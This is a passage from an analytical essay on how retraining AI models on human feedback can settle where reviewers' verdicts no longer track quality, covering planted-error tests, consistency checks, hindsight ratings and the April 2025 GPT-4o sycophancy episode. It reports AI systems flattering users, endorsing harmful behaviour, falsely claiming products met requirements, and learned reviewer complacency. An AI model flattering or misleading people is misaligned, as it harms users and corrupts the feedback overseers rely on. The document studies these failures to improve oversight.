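Carroll and colleagues consider standard RLHF closest to using the final ratings or looking one step ahead, because annotators judge an answer after reading it. A developer who never updated the first reward model would be using the starting ratings. Updating it regularly may not prevent lock-in, because once Bob is converted, he will say he wants more conspiracy theories, and the next reward model will learn that preference.

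Training on the uninfluenced baseline corresponds to the fourth answer. It protects reviewers' standards from the assistant's influence, but it also discards anything useful they have learned from the assistant.

The structure of the problem alone doesn't determine the right answer. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. After exercising, she is glad of the nudges and wants them in future, even when she is tired. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, yet many people would approve of the AI's influence on Diana and object to its influence on Bob. No rule that uses only those numbers can treat the two cases differently. A fuller description could distinguish them, but someone would have to decide which extra facts matter.

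### Telling learning from corruption

Distance from the baseline measures influence but not harm. Uninfluenced judgements were never especially good: unassisted reviewers miss bugs and have prejudices, and the baseline in the linear model includes the bias c as well as quality. People can also learn from a model, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did from the accurate algorithm.

The objection is right about accuracy, but the baseline is also valuable because its errors are independent of the model's. Suppose 15 of every 100 changes contain an ordinary bug and 5 contain a bug caused by the assistant's own misunderstanding. Reviewers who have learned from the assistant catch 90% of the first kind and none of the second, while unexposed reviewers catch half of each. At first, the exposed reviewers catch more bugs, 13.5 compared with 10. But if retraining removes nine-tenths of the ordinary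 bugs, 6.5 bugs are left per 100 changes, and the exposed reviewers catch only about 1.4 of them, compared with about 3.3 for the unexposed.

One way to tell whether reviewers have learned something or been corrupted is to check whether their new standard leads to better outcomes. If reviewers have come to prefer a certain kind of error handling, the developer can check whether code written that way fails less often. This is good evidence, but it takes a lot of data. Reliably distinguishing a failure rate of 4% from one of 5% takes about 6,700 changes of each kind. Changes that reviewers reject never go into use, so the records may contain no outcomes for the style they have turned against. The test also doesn't apply to matters of taste, where no later failure would show that either standard was wrong.

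Another proposal is to ask whether people would endorse the change if they knew exactly what had caused it. Philosophers have long used idealised judges like this, such as Roderick Firth's ideal observer, who knows everything. Carroll and colleagues point out that no real person does. A practical version would be to tell reviewers that they may like a style only because they have seen it 2,000 times, and then ask whether they still prefer it. If they don't, the preference was probably just familiarity. We learn little if they do, because Bob would also endorse his conversion, and Wu's annotators defended choices they had never made.

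Armstrong and colleagues' definition suggests a third test, although they don't propose it. If reviewers are learning about code, the beliefs they form should depend on facts about code and not on which assistant they used. The test is whether an assistant with the opposite habit would have taught them the opposite standard. One group of reviewers could work with an assistant that hides failures and another with an assistant that reports them. If each group comes to prefer its own assistant's habit, at least one group has adopted a standard for reasons unrelated to its merits. If both come to prefer reporting failures, they have more likely learned something about code.

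This comparison doesn't require anyone who has never used AI, so it remains possible after the unexposed reviewers are gone. It does require assistants that really differ. If both assistants neglect tests, both groups may come to regard tests as clutter, and their agreement would look like the result of learning rather than of the assistants' influence.

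## How can one tell whether a stable point is uninformative?

Giving two groups of reviewers different assistants takes months, so a developer whose retraining loop has settled will probably look first at the figures it already has. Those figures can't show whether the stable point is uninformative, because they all come from the verdicts in doubt. The developer needs evidence from outside the loop, such as errors whose correct answers are known or a record of what happened after approval.

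### Figures that look the same either way

A high approval rate is compatible with both excellent and poor code. The complacent reviewer in the earlier examples approves about 97% of changes when a fifth of them are bad. A reviewer who approves 98% of good changes and 30% of bad ones also approves about 97% when only 1.5% of the changes are bad.

High agreement between overseers doesn't show that their feedback is informative, because people who approve nearly everything also agree with each other. Two complacent reviewers who judge the same change independently will agree 95% of the time. Two reviewers as careful as the one in the first examples, looking at equally good code, will agree only 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa helps by correcting for chance, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The careful pair scores 0.46 and the complacent pair 0.05. But the correction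 doesn't help if reviewers share a mistake. Two people who reject every change in an unfamiliar style and approve the rest have a kappa of 1, however bad the code is.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes one way overseers might come to share a bias. Raters who work for long periods under stress, or with distressing material, might all start to favour comforting answers. If this affects 20% of judgements and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting answer in those cases, the overall preference for it rises from, say, 50% to 53%. Hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't remove this shift, and training can enlarge it. The shift adds 0.12 to the comforting answer's reward advantage. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a weight of 0.1, ideal training then multiplies the odds of that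 answer by exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3.

Shared working conditions also make a large pool of raters less informative than it looks. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is a guess because nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

Good calibration in a reward model also doesn't show whether a stable point is informative. Developers usually test a reward model on verdicts held back from training, but those verdicts come from the same raters and contain the same bias. If raters approve 97% of changes, a reward model that gives every change a 97% chance of approval is perfectly calibrated, whether 1.5% or 20% of the changes are bad.

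The fact that retraining changes little can't distinguish a good stable point from a bad one, because it is true of every stable point by definition. It isn't firm evidence of stability either, because a loop in which the model's influence is very strong can keep changing slowly for years.

### Estimating influence from three versions

While a loop is still moving, a developer can estimate the model's influence, b, from three successive versions, as in the last section's example with a single code change. With many outputs, Hardt combines the two movements in each output's score, from the first version to the second and from the second to the third:

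b = Σ (first movement × second movement) / Σ (first movement)²

Suppose one change's score moves by 0.08 and then 0.06, while another's moves by −0.04 and then −0.02. The formula gives 0.0056/0.008, or 0.7. The separate ratios are 0.75 and 0.5, and the formula gives more weight to the change whose score moved further. If training includes a penalty δ, the developer multiplies the result by 1 + δ.

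The method fails once successive versions are identical. In a real loop they never quite are, because each round trains on a finite sample, but the result is arguably worse, since the formula then gives a misleading estimate. Suppose the loop has settled and independent sampling errors cause all the remaining movement. A version whose score is too high by chance tends to be followed by one with a lower score, so successive changes in score tend to have opposite signs. In the linear model without a penalty, the formula then gives about −(1 − b)/2. If b is actually 0.9, the estimate is −0.05, and the developer would conclude that the model has almost no influence on its reviewers.

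A developer who knew that all the movement was noise could correct for this, but changes in the reviewers' standards cause movement too.

Even a perfect estimate would not answer the main question, because s, the part of the score that doesn't depend on the model, includes lasting bias as well as quality. For example, the reviewer who approves everything has a b of zero, which looks ideal.

### Planting errors with known answers

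A more direct test is to slip defective changes into the assistant's normal work and count how many the reviewers reject. Mitchell and colleagues call such items canaries and suggest that a company respond to missed ones by giving the reviewer a break, a different task or more training. They propose using canaries with overseers of AI agents but don't test the idea.

Small tests give only rough estimates. If a reviewer catches 20 of 50 planted errors, the 95% range for the true catch rate is roughly 26% to 54%. Narrowing the range to 5 percentage points either side takes about 370 planted errors, which is a lot to give one reviewer.

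The catch rate also means little without the false alarm rate, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) reports tests of both for an AI research system. Its developers planted 65 defects, such as a flipped sign or a confusion of degrees with radians, and added 69 changes with no planted defect. The system's checks together stopped 64 of the 65 defects. But when the developers tried different AI models as the reviewer, the three that detected the most defects also rejected the most defect-free changes.

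The main reviewing model rejected 46 defective changes, and in 44 cases its stated reason was the planted defect. The false alarms were harder to interpret, because most of the objections to "defect-free" changes were about real weaknesses in the code or its tests. Some of what looked like overcaution was therefore good reviewing.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise ranks error detection below what it calls synergy, in which overseers also leave good outputs alone. For retraining, the key figure is the gap between the rejection rates for errors and for good changes. A reviewer who rejects 40% of planted errors and 38% of good changes provides almost no information about quality.

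Planted errors may also be easier to fix than real ones. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students on an introductory programming course who used an AI to write code. When the AI's code was correct, the software usually planted a small bug in it, such as counting each item twice, and when the code was already wrong, students received it unchanged. After the first bug in a session, students' next attempt succeeded 90% of the time if the bug was planted and 51% if it was the AI's own. Students who edited the code directly typically changed 4 characters for a planted bug and 24 for one of the AI's own.

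Pădurean and colleagues warn that this is not a fair comparison of difficulty, because students saw a planted bug only after writing a prompt good enough to produce correct code. The students also knew that the code had failed its tests, so the study measured repair rather than detection. Still, a developer who plants one-character bugs will probably overestimate how well reviewers catch the assistant's own mistakes.

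Reusing the assistant's past mistakes would make the test more realistic. The astrophysics test did this with 11 errors that its reviewer had objected to in real work. But only mistakes that someone noticed can be reused, so a test built this way will have too few of the errors that reviewers tend to miss.

### Asking for the same judgement again

Overseers can be tested for consistency by having them rate the same item more than once, even when no one knows the correct rating. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a set of human ratings of chatbot replies. One annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases, an annotator gave an identical exchange two scores at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 35. The researchers judged that in 25 of these cases the annotator had no real opinion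 to report.

Those cases were chosen because their scores were inconsistent, so they don't show how common the problem is. Scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) of identical or very similar exchanges, which is a better guide. It also doesn't matter much how people rate a greeting. A more worrying example comes from PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded request for essentially the same thing.

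Having the same person rate the same items twice gives an upper limit on how informative their feedback can be. If the person's errors on the two occasions are independent, the correlation between a single rating and true quality can't exceed the square root of the correlation between the two sets of ratings. For example, if the two sets correlate at 0.25, a single rating correlates with true quality at 0.5 at most.

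High consistency does not guarantee that feedback tracks quality at all. A reviewer who approves everything is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also note that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check while measuring the wrong thing. People may also appear consistent because they remember their first answer and repeat it.

A related approach is to check whether verdicts change with something unrelated to the output. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters' preference for comforting answers grows with their exposure to distressing material, which only companies with records of individual raters could test. For outsiders, they propose auditing finished models with 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. A model shaped by stressed raters should offer comfort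 unusually early and strongly on the distressing prompts but not on the neutral ones.

The audit is still a proposal. A pilot is planned on three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, but has not been run. It would show whether the audit's measures of comforting language work, but not whether raters' stress caused any of that language. The paper also states that it has no direct evidence of such a shift among the people who supply RLHF preferences.

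### Changing the model on purpose

A developer can also test a stable point by changing the displayed score and seeing whether reviewers' scores follow. Suppose the score of a code change has settled at 0.4. As the last section showed, reviewers might be judging entirely for themselves (s = 0.4, b = 0) or mostly repeating the displayed score (s = 0.04, b = 0.9). The developer could raise the displayed score by 0.1 on a random half of all code changes, without altering the code. Reviewers' scores would stay the same in the first case and rise by 0.09 in the second. If their scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, about 1,800 code changes in each half would be enough to estimate b to within 0.2.

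Because the split is random, a new company policy would affect both halves equally and wouldn't distort the estimate. Spillovers would be harder to deal with, as when a high score for one kind of change makes reviewers kinder to another. Under Hardt's mathematics, the developer would then need as many independent movements as the model has parameters. That is infeasible for a large neural network, though the developer could still test a few suspected spillovers.

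Altering displayed scores measures the model's influence. To learn whether verdicts respond to quality, the developer has to change the quality, for instance by giving some users an older version that makes more errors. In the example from the start, a 20-point fall in the share of good changes lowered the careful reviewer's approval rate by 13 points and the complacent reviewer's by 2.

The older version has to be worse in a way that reviewers might be failing to notice. If it crashes more often, approval will fall even among reviewers who notice only crashes. The developer also needs outside evidence that the older version is worse, and some users have to put up with it. A short trial also misses the effect of standards that reviewers absorbed over months, because those won't revert in a week. Both trials described here follow from the linear model and the earlier arithmetic, and none of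 the studies in this section ran them on a settled loop.

### Watching how people check

Companies can measure reviewers' attention without planting or changing anything. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review time falls while approval stays constant, whether people overrule an AI agent less as they tire, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that Goodhart's law applies to it. For example, reviewers who know they are being timed can leave the window open while they do something else.

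Honest measurements of overseers' speed and confidence are ambiguous too. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that lists a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. A company would therefore have been wrong to see their speed as carelessness or to be reassured by their confidence. Extra checking doesn't guarantee that overseers will find errors either. In Dissanayake and colleagues' silent-defect tasks, rerunning the supplied checks could never reveal the defect, however long someone spent on it.

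Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked for signs of declining attention in public code from AI projects, excluding accounts that submit changes in bulk. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the share of changes without visible AI use that received a human review stayed at about 80%. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the earlier rate on those changes, and to 36% of it on changes with signs of AI use. Regular contributors were also submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may have been short of time, or more of the code may have been routine. Bodkin and colleagues treat such figures only as a reason to investigate further, and warn that stable figures are not evidence of good understanding.

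Under one proposal, independent auditors would choose a piece of AI research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and call a meeting at short notice. The people responsible would have to explain the work without help from an AI. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would pause every release that depended on it.

A few random audits would reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because 0.75 to the power of 17 is below 0.01. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only half, the first case would require 35 audits instead of 17.

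Nobody has piloted these audits, and they would test whether a team can explain a change it approved, which is slightly different from testing the quality of its feedback. If the team can't explain the change, its approval is probably weak evidence that the change is good. But a team that passes has shown only that it could have judged the change well, and it may still have approved it without careful review.

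### Waiting for the outcome

Overseers sometimes give better verdicts once they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *RLHS* (2025) with chatbots that advise shoppers. They trained one chatbot on verdicts given right after the conversation and another on verdicts given after a simulated purchase and its result. To keep this practical, a larger language model played the customers, simulated the results and supplied the verdicts.

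Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and had to ask the chatbot which items met it. People rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The researchers also calculated each person's true utility, which was −1 for an unsuitable item, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable item.

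| | Chatbot trained on immediate verdicts | Chatbot trained on hindsight verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An ordinary retraining loop would record only the top row, where the chatbots look equally good. The study also comes close to directly measuring whether feedback is informative. People's immediate ratings correlated with their true utility when they used the chatbot trained on hindsight verdicts, but the study found no significant correlation for the one trained on immediate verdicts. People did the same task with both chatbots, so the difference came from what each chatbot had learned to say. In one simplified example, the chatbot trained on immediate verdicts claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

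This is the best-tested method in this section, but the test conditions were favourable because the requirements were clear-cut and the answer arrived within minutes. People who bought nothing got no new information, so hindsight couldn't expose a chatbot that had talked them out of a good purchase. Rejected code presents the same problem. The study also used only one round of training on simulated verdicts, so it shows that hindsight can expose uninformative ratings, but not that a retraining loop had settled on them.

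### Reading the results together

Suppose two companies run the same tests on their coding assistants, with these results:

| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Approval rate the reward model predicts | 97% | 97% |
| Agreement between two reviewers | 96% | 95% |
| Change in approval after the latest retraining | Under 0.1 points | Under 0.1 points |
| Planted errors rejected | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
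| Known good changes rejected | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Fall in approval when a version makes 20 points more bad changes | 14 points | 2 points |
| Defects later traced to 1,000 approved changes | 0 or 1 | 19 |

The top four rows are practically identical, but the planted errors make it possible to interpret them. Company X's reviewers reject 3% of changes. Even if all of those were bad, a catch rate of 70% would mean that at most 3/0.7, or about 4%, of the assistant's changes are bad. Allowing for the small number of planted errors raises that limit only to between 5% and 6%. Company Y's reviewers also reject 3% of changes, but with a catch rate of 10%, up to 3/0.1, or 30%, of its changes could be bad. Given the uncertainty in that catch rate, more than half could be bad.

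The trial with a worse version supports the same interpretation. If Company X's assistant got worse, approval would fall sharply and retraining would have something to correct. At Company Y, even a large decline in quality would barely change approval. Company X's assistant has probably stopped changing because little is left to fix, and Company Y's because the reviewers' verdicts contain almost no information about what needs fixing.

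The traced defects help check whether the planted errors are a good test of the reviewers. Suppose Company X had caught 35 of the 50 planted errors but later traced 19 defects to its approved changes. Its reviewers would be poor at spotting the assistant's own errors despite being good at spotting the ones the testers thought of, perhaps because they had come to share the assistant's misunderstandings. Planting more errors of the same kind wouldn't help, so the company would need to compare its reviewers' verdicts with those of evaluators kept away from the assistant, or with a fixed reference set of judgements.

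## Do real training loops settle at such points?

Companies X and Y are hypothetical. None of the studies discussed here followed a real retraining loop to a stable point and measured the true quality of its outputs, so the evidence is partial. One experiment suggests that a loop built on an easily checked task would settle at a good level. Ratings from chatbot users are less reassuring, because people often prefer answers that serve them badly. But in the best-known case, the developer withdrew the model within days.

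### A loop that would probably settle well

In the most direct experiment, Sühr and colleagues had people solve knapsack problems with a model's help. Each problem listed 18 items, and participants had three minutes to pick the most valuable set within the weight limit. A computer can find the best set exactly, so the researchers could measure the true quality of each answer as a percentage of the maximum value.

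Some participants worked alone. Others saw suggestions from one of six models, whose own answers averaged between 72% and 92% of the maximum. The researchers also considered a company that keeps training new models on people's answers. They proved that if people never make the suggestions worse, quality never falls from one round to the next and the loop eventually settles. They also proved that if people never improve the suggestions, quality never rises and the loop still settles, possibly at a very poor level. Both proofs assume that each new model exactly matches the quality of people's answers.

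| Suggestions | Quality of the suggestions | Quality of people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.9% |
| Worst model | 72% | 89.4% |
| Best model | 92% | 92.6% |

Under that assumption, a company that started with the worst model would have one at about 89% after a single round. Sühr and colleagues put the stable point at about 92%, because people's improvement on the best model was too small to distinguish from zero. They tested no better model, so the true stable point may be somewhat higher. When they counted only perfect answers, they found no stable point in the range they tested.

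This is nearly the opposite of an uninformative stable point. Suggestions that were 20 points better raised people's results by only about 3 points, so people mostly relied on their own work. If a faulty update cut the model's quality from 92% to 72%, people's next answers would restore most of the lost quality.

One warning sign was that people sometimes submitted a worse answer than the suggestion, even though the screen showed the value of both. As the suggestions improved, people followed them more often, but those who didn't were more likely to submit something worse. If people had always submitted the better answer, the stable point would have moved above 92%.

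Bonuses made no detectable difference to participants' results. Participants earned £2 if they averaged at least 70%, and some could earn a bonus of 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point above that. The largest bonus would triple the pay of someone who averaged 90%, but average results stayed between 88.6% and 90% at every bonus level. The researchers varied the bonus only for people working without suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show whether higher pay would make people check a model's work more carefully.

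They also didn't run the loop. They trained the six models on optimal answers rather than participants' answers, and each participant took part only once. *Towards Equilibrium in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) presents the same experiment in shorter form, so it doesn't count as a replication.

The knapsack task is more like writing code with a complete set of tests than like rating a chatbot. The value of each answer is a number on the screen, so an answer can't contain a hidden defect and nobody's idea of a good answer drifts. Participants also produced their own answers, whereas someone rating a chatbot may never work out the right answer. If people sometimes pick the lower of two visible numbers, they will presumably make more mistakes when comparing two pieces of advice.

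### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT shows what can happen when there is no such number. On 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse.

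Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on its standard test sets, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their responses with other users'. The group seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks had no specific test for it. The company released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

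The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal. The model was trained partly to earn thumbs-ups, and OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, along with preferences between answers and how much people use the model. If users' ratings favoured flattery, both the training and the test would favour it.

The problem became obvious once everyone had the update and users complained publicly. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article about the episode, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, heard from several journalists who wanted to cover the story.

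By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and thanked the people who had spoken up. Public criticism probably sped up the reversal, but OpenAI had also been monitoring usage and user feedback, and didn't say how much each contributed.

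The episode shows that a company can train on users' approval, test for it and release a worse model. It's unclear how much of the damage came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI didn't report results for a version trained without them.

It also does not show a loop settling, because the update was in general use for only a few days. That left little time for users' standards to change or for OpenAI to train a successor on their reactions. In the linear model of feedback, the problem looks more like a lasting bias towards agreement (c) than the model's influence on its users (b).

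The sudden change may have helped users notice the flattery, because they could compare the new version with the one they had used a week earlier. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If it had spread the same increase in flattery over all five, fewer people might have noticed, and each version would have passed an A/B test against the slightly less flattering one before it.

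### Do people rate harmful answers more highly?

Experiments support OpenAI's suspicion about user ratings. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first tested eleven models on requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

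The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows how much supportive replies changed average answers on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined conflict, reply's style varied | Imagined conflict, reply's supposed author varied | Chat about a real conflict |
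|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People therefore gave higher ratings to replies that made them less willing to repair a relationship. Telling them that an AI wrote the reply lowered their opinion of it but didn't protect them from its effect.

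The 0.46-point difference in ratings in the chat experiment is modest, about a third of a standard deviation judging from its margin of error. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random participant from the supportive group would give a higher rating than one from the critical group about 59% of the time. But training can magnify a modest preference. If overseers chose supportive answers in 59% of direct comparisons, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model had a weight of 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of a supportive answer by roughly 40.

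This calculation probably exaggerates the effect on real products. The experiments compared support with outright disapproval, and a tactful answer that mentioned the other person's point of view might have been rated as highly as flattery. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at ratings from ordinary use. They had an AI classifier search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that the user might form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't really their own or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations.

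Among over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. When users had apparently acted on Claude's advice, ratings depended on the kind of harm. People who had sent a message that Claude wrote, for example, often regretted it, and conversations of that kind were rated below average. But people who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings.

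This points to a limit of asking for ratings after the outcome is known, which worked well for the shopping chatbots. Someone whose message ends a friendship may realise that the advice was bad, but a person who has come to believe in a conspiracy may never find out, and might give an even higher rating later.

The ratings can't show what caused the difference. People rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better answer to the same question. Those who leave ratings may also differ from other users. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. A change in who used the chatbot or left ratings might explain this rise. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain it, because the share also rose within those topics.

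A reward model doesn't have to share its users' bias. Sharma and colleagues took 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful answers, generated 32 answers to each, and let a standard reward model pick the best. Its choices were about as likely to be harmful as answers picked at random, so training against it would push the assistant neither towards such answers nor away from them. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, which suggests that users' ratings alone don't determine how its models behave.

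### What keeps a loop from settling

Automatic checks are the strongest protection. If a program can establish whether code works, training doesn't depend on a tired reviewer's approval. But automatic checks cover only part of quality. As training removes the errors they catch, more of the remaining errors are ones that only a person could find. The reviewer's attention therefore becomes more important, even though it seems less necessary.

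New overseers also help if they arrive with careful habits and standards of their own, but the benefit shrinks the longer they stay. If overseers become complacent after six months and leave after two years, three-quarters of verdicts still come from complacent overseers. A company could rotate people more quickly, but it would lose experienced overseers, and the new ones may already have picked up their standards from similar models elsewhere.

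Visible failures can interrupt a training loop, as they did for GPT-4o. This offers little protection against defects that nobody notices, or against a decline so gradual that no single version looks like a failure.

Users who leave can force a company to act if it notices the loss, but their departure also makes the remaining feedback look better. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users who all rate it equally often. If 600 like flattery and approve of 90% of its answers, while 400 dislike it and approve of 50%, overall approval is 74%. If half of those who dislike flattery then leave, approval rises to 80%, although the chatbot hasn't changed. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who received supportive replies were more willing to come back, so the users who leave may well be those whose criticism the developer most needs.

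Rapid change in the models doesn't always keep the loop from settling. If a developer keeps introducing new training data, reward signals and underlying models, the loop may never settle. But a developer who only retrains more often on the same kind of feedback will reach a stable point sooner. The slow loop in the earlier example, where the model's influence had a weight of 0.97, needed about 117 rounds to remove 97% of its starting error. That would take more than 23 years at five updates a year, but 24 days at Cursor's fastest pace.

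Reviewers' habits change over months, so a loop that fast would settle long before the habits did, then follow them as they slowly changed. Each retraining would make almost no difference, so the loop would look stable to the developer throughout, even if the reviewers gradually stopped checking.

### What helps a loop settle badly

Mitchell and colleagues point out that AI agents generate plans, actions and results faster than people can meaningfully review them. In the public AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, reviewers' comments per line fell by about the same factor as code per contributor grew. By mid-2026, reviewers were writing about as many comments per contributor as in early 2024, or slightly more, but for nearly three times as much code. Their effort may therefore not have fallen.

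When AI writes most of the code under review, reviewers also see fewer alternative ways to solve a problem. Human-written code used to supply some of the variety that could correct a training loop in which the assistant never writes tests.

Developers can handle the volume by using AI judges, which don't get tired but may share the assistant's mistakes from the start. Using them also removes several of the protections above, because an AI judge never leaves, complains to a journalist or has to live with the results of bad advice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the move towards AI feedback makes human feedback less likely to keep correcting models.

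Users' preferences can also undermine the remedies. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance, such as those that make them form their own view before seeing the AI's. If a developer trains or selects products by user ratings, the features that keep people alert may be among the first it removes.

A leading chatbot or coding assistant seems unlikely to settle completely, because its developer keeps changing the model for reasons unrelated to user feedback. More plausibly, feedback stops reflecting one aspect of quality, and stays that way while the model improves in other respects. For example, if reviewers had stopped noticing whether code was maintainable, a coding assistant could pass more tests every month while its code became no easier to maintain, and the overall progress would make the problem harder to see.

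### The missing field study

To observe an uninformative stable point directly, researchers would need real overseers, repeated retraining on their feedback, and a measure of quality that doesn't depend on that feedback. The closest evidence lacks at least one of these:

| Evidence | Overseers | Retraining on their feedback | Separate measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack experiment | Paid participants | None | Yes, the exact best answer |
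| Experiment on judging faces | Paid participants | One round | Yes, the actual mix of faces |
| Simulated RLHF | A fixed AI model | Four rounds | No, the overseer's scores defined quality |
| GPT-4o update | ChatGPT users | One update | No |
| Ratings of Claude conversations | Claude users | Not examined | Only an AI classifier's estimate of risk |

Companies such as Cursor and Meta run training loops with real people over many rounds. But for its suggestion model, Cursor has mainly published how often users accept the suggestions, which isn't a measure of quality separate from user feedback.

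The lack of a documented case is only slight evidence that such points are rare. A company whose loop had settled at one would have no obvious reason to investigate, because its usual metrics would look good. The failures that become public are mostly those that somebody noticed, as with GPT-4o, and a loop in which people still notice failures hasn't settled at a point where feedback no longer tracks quality.
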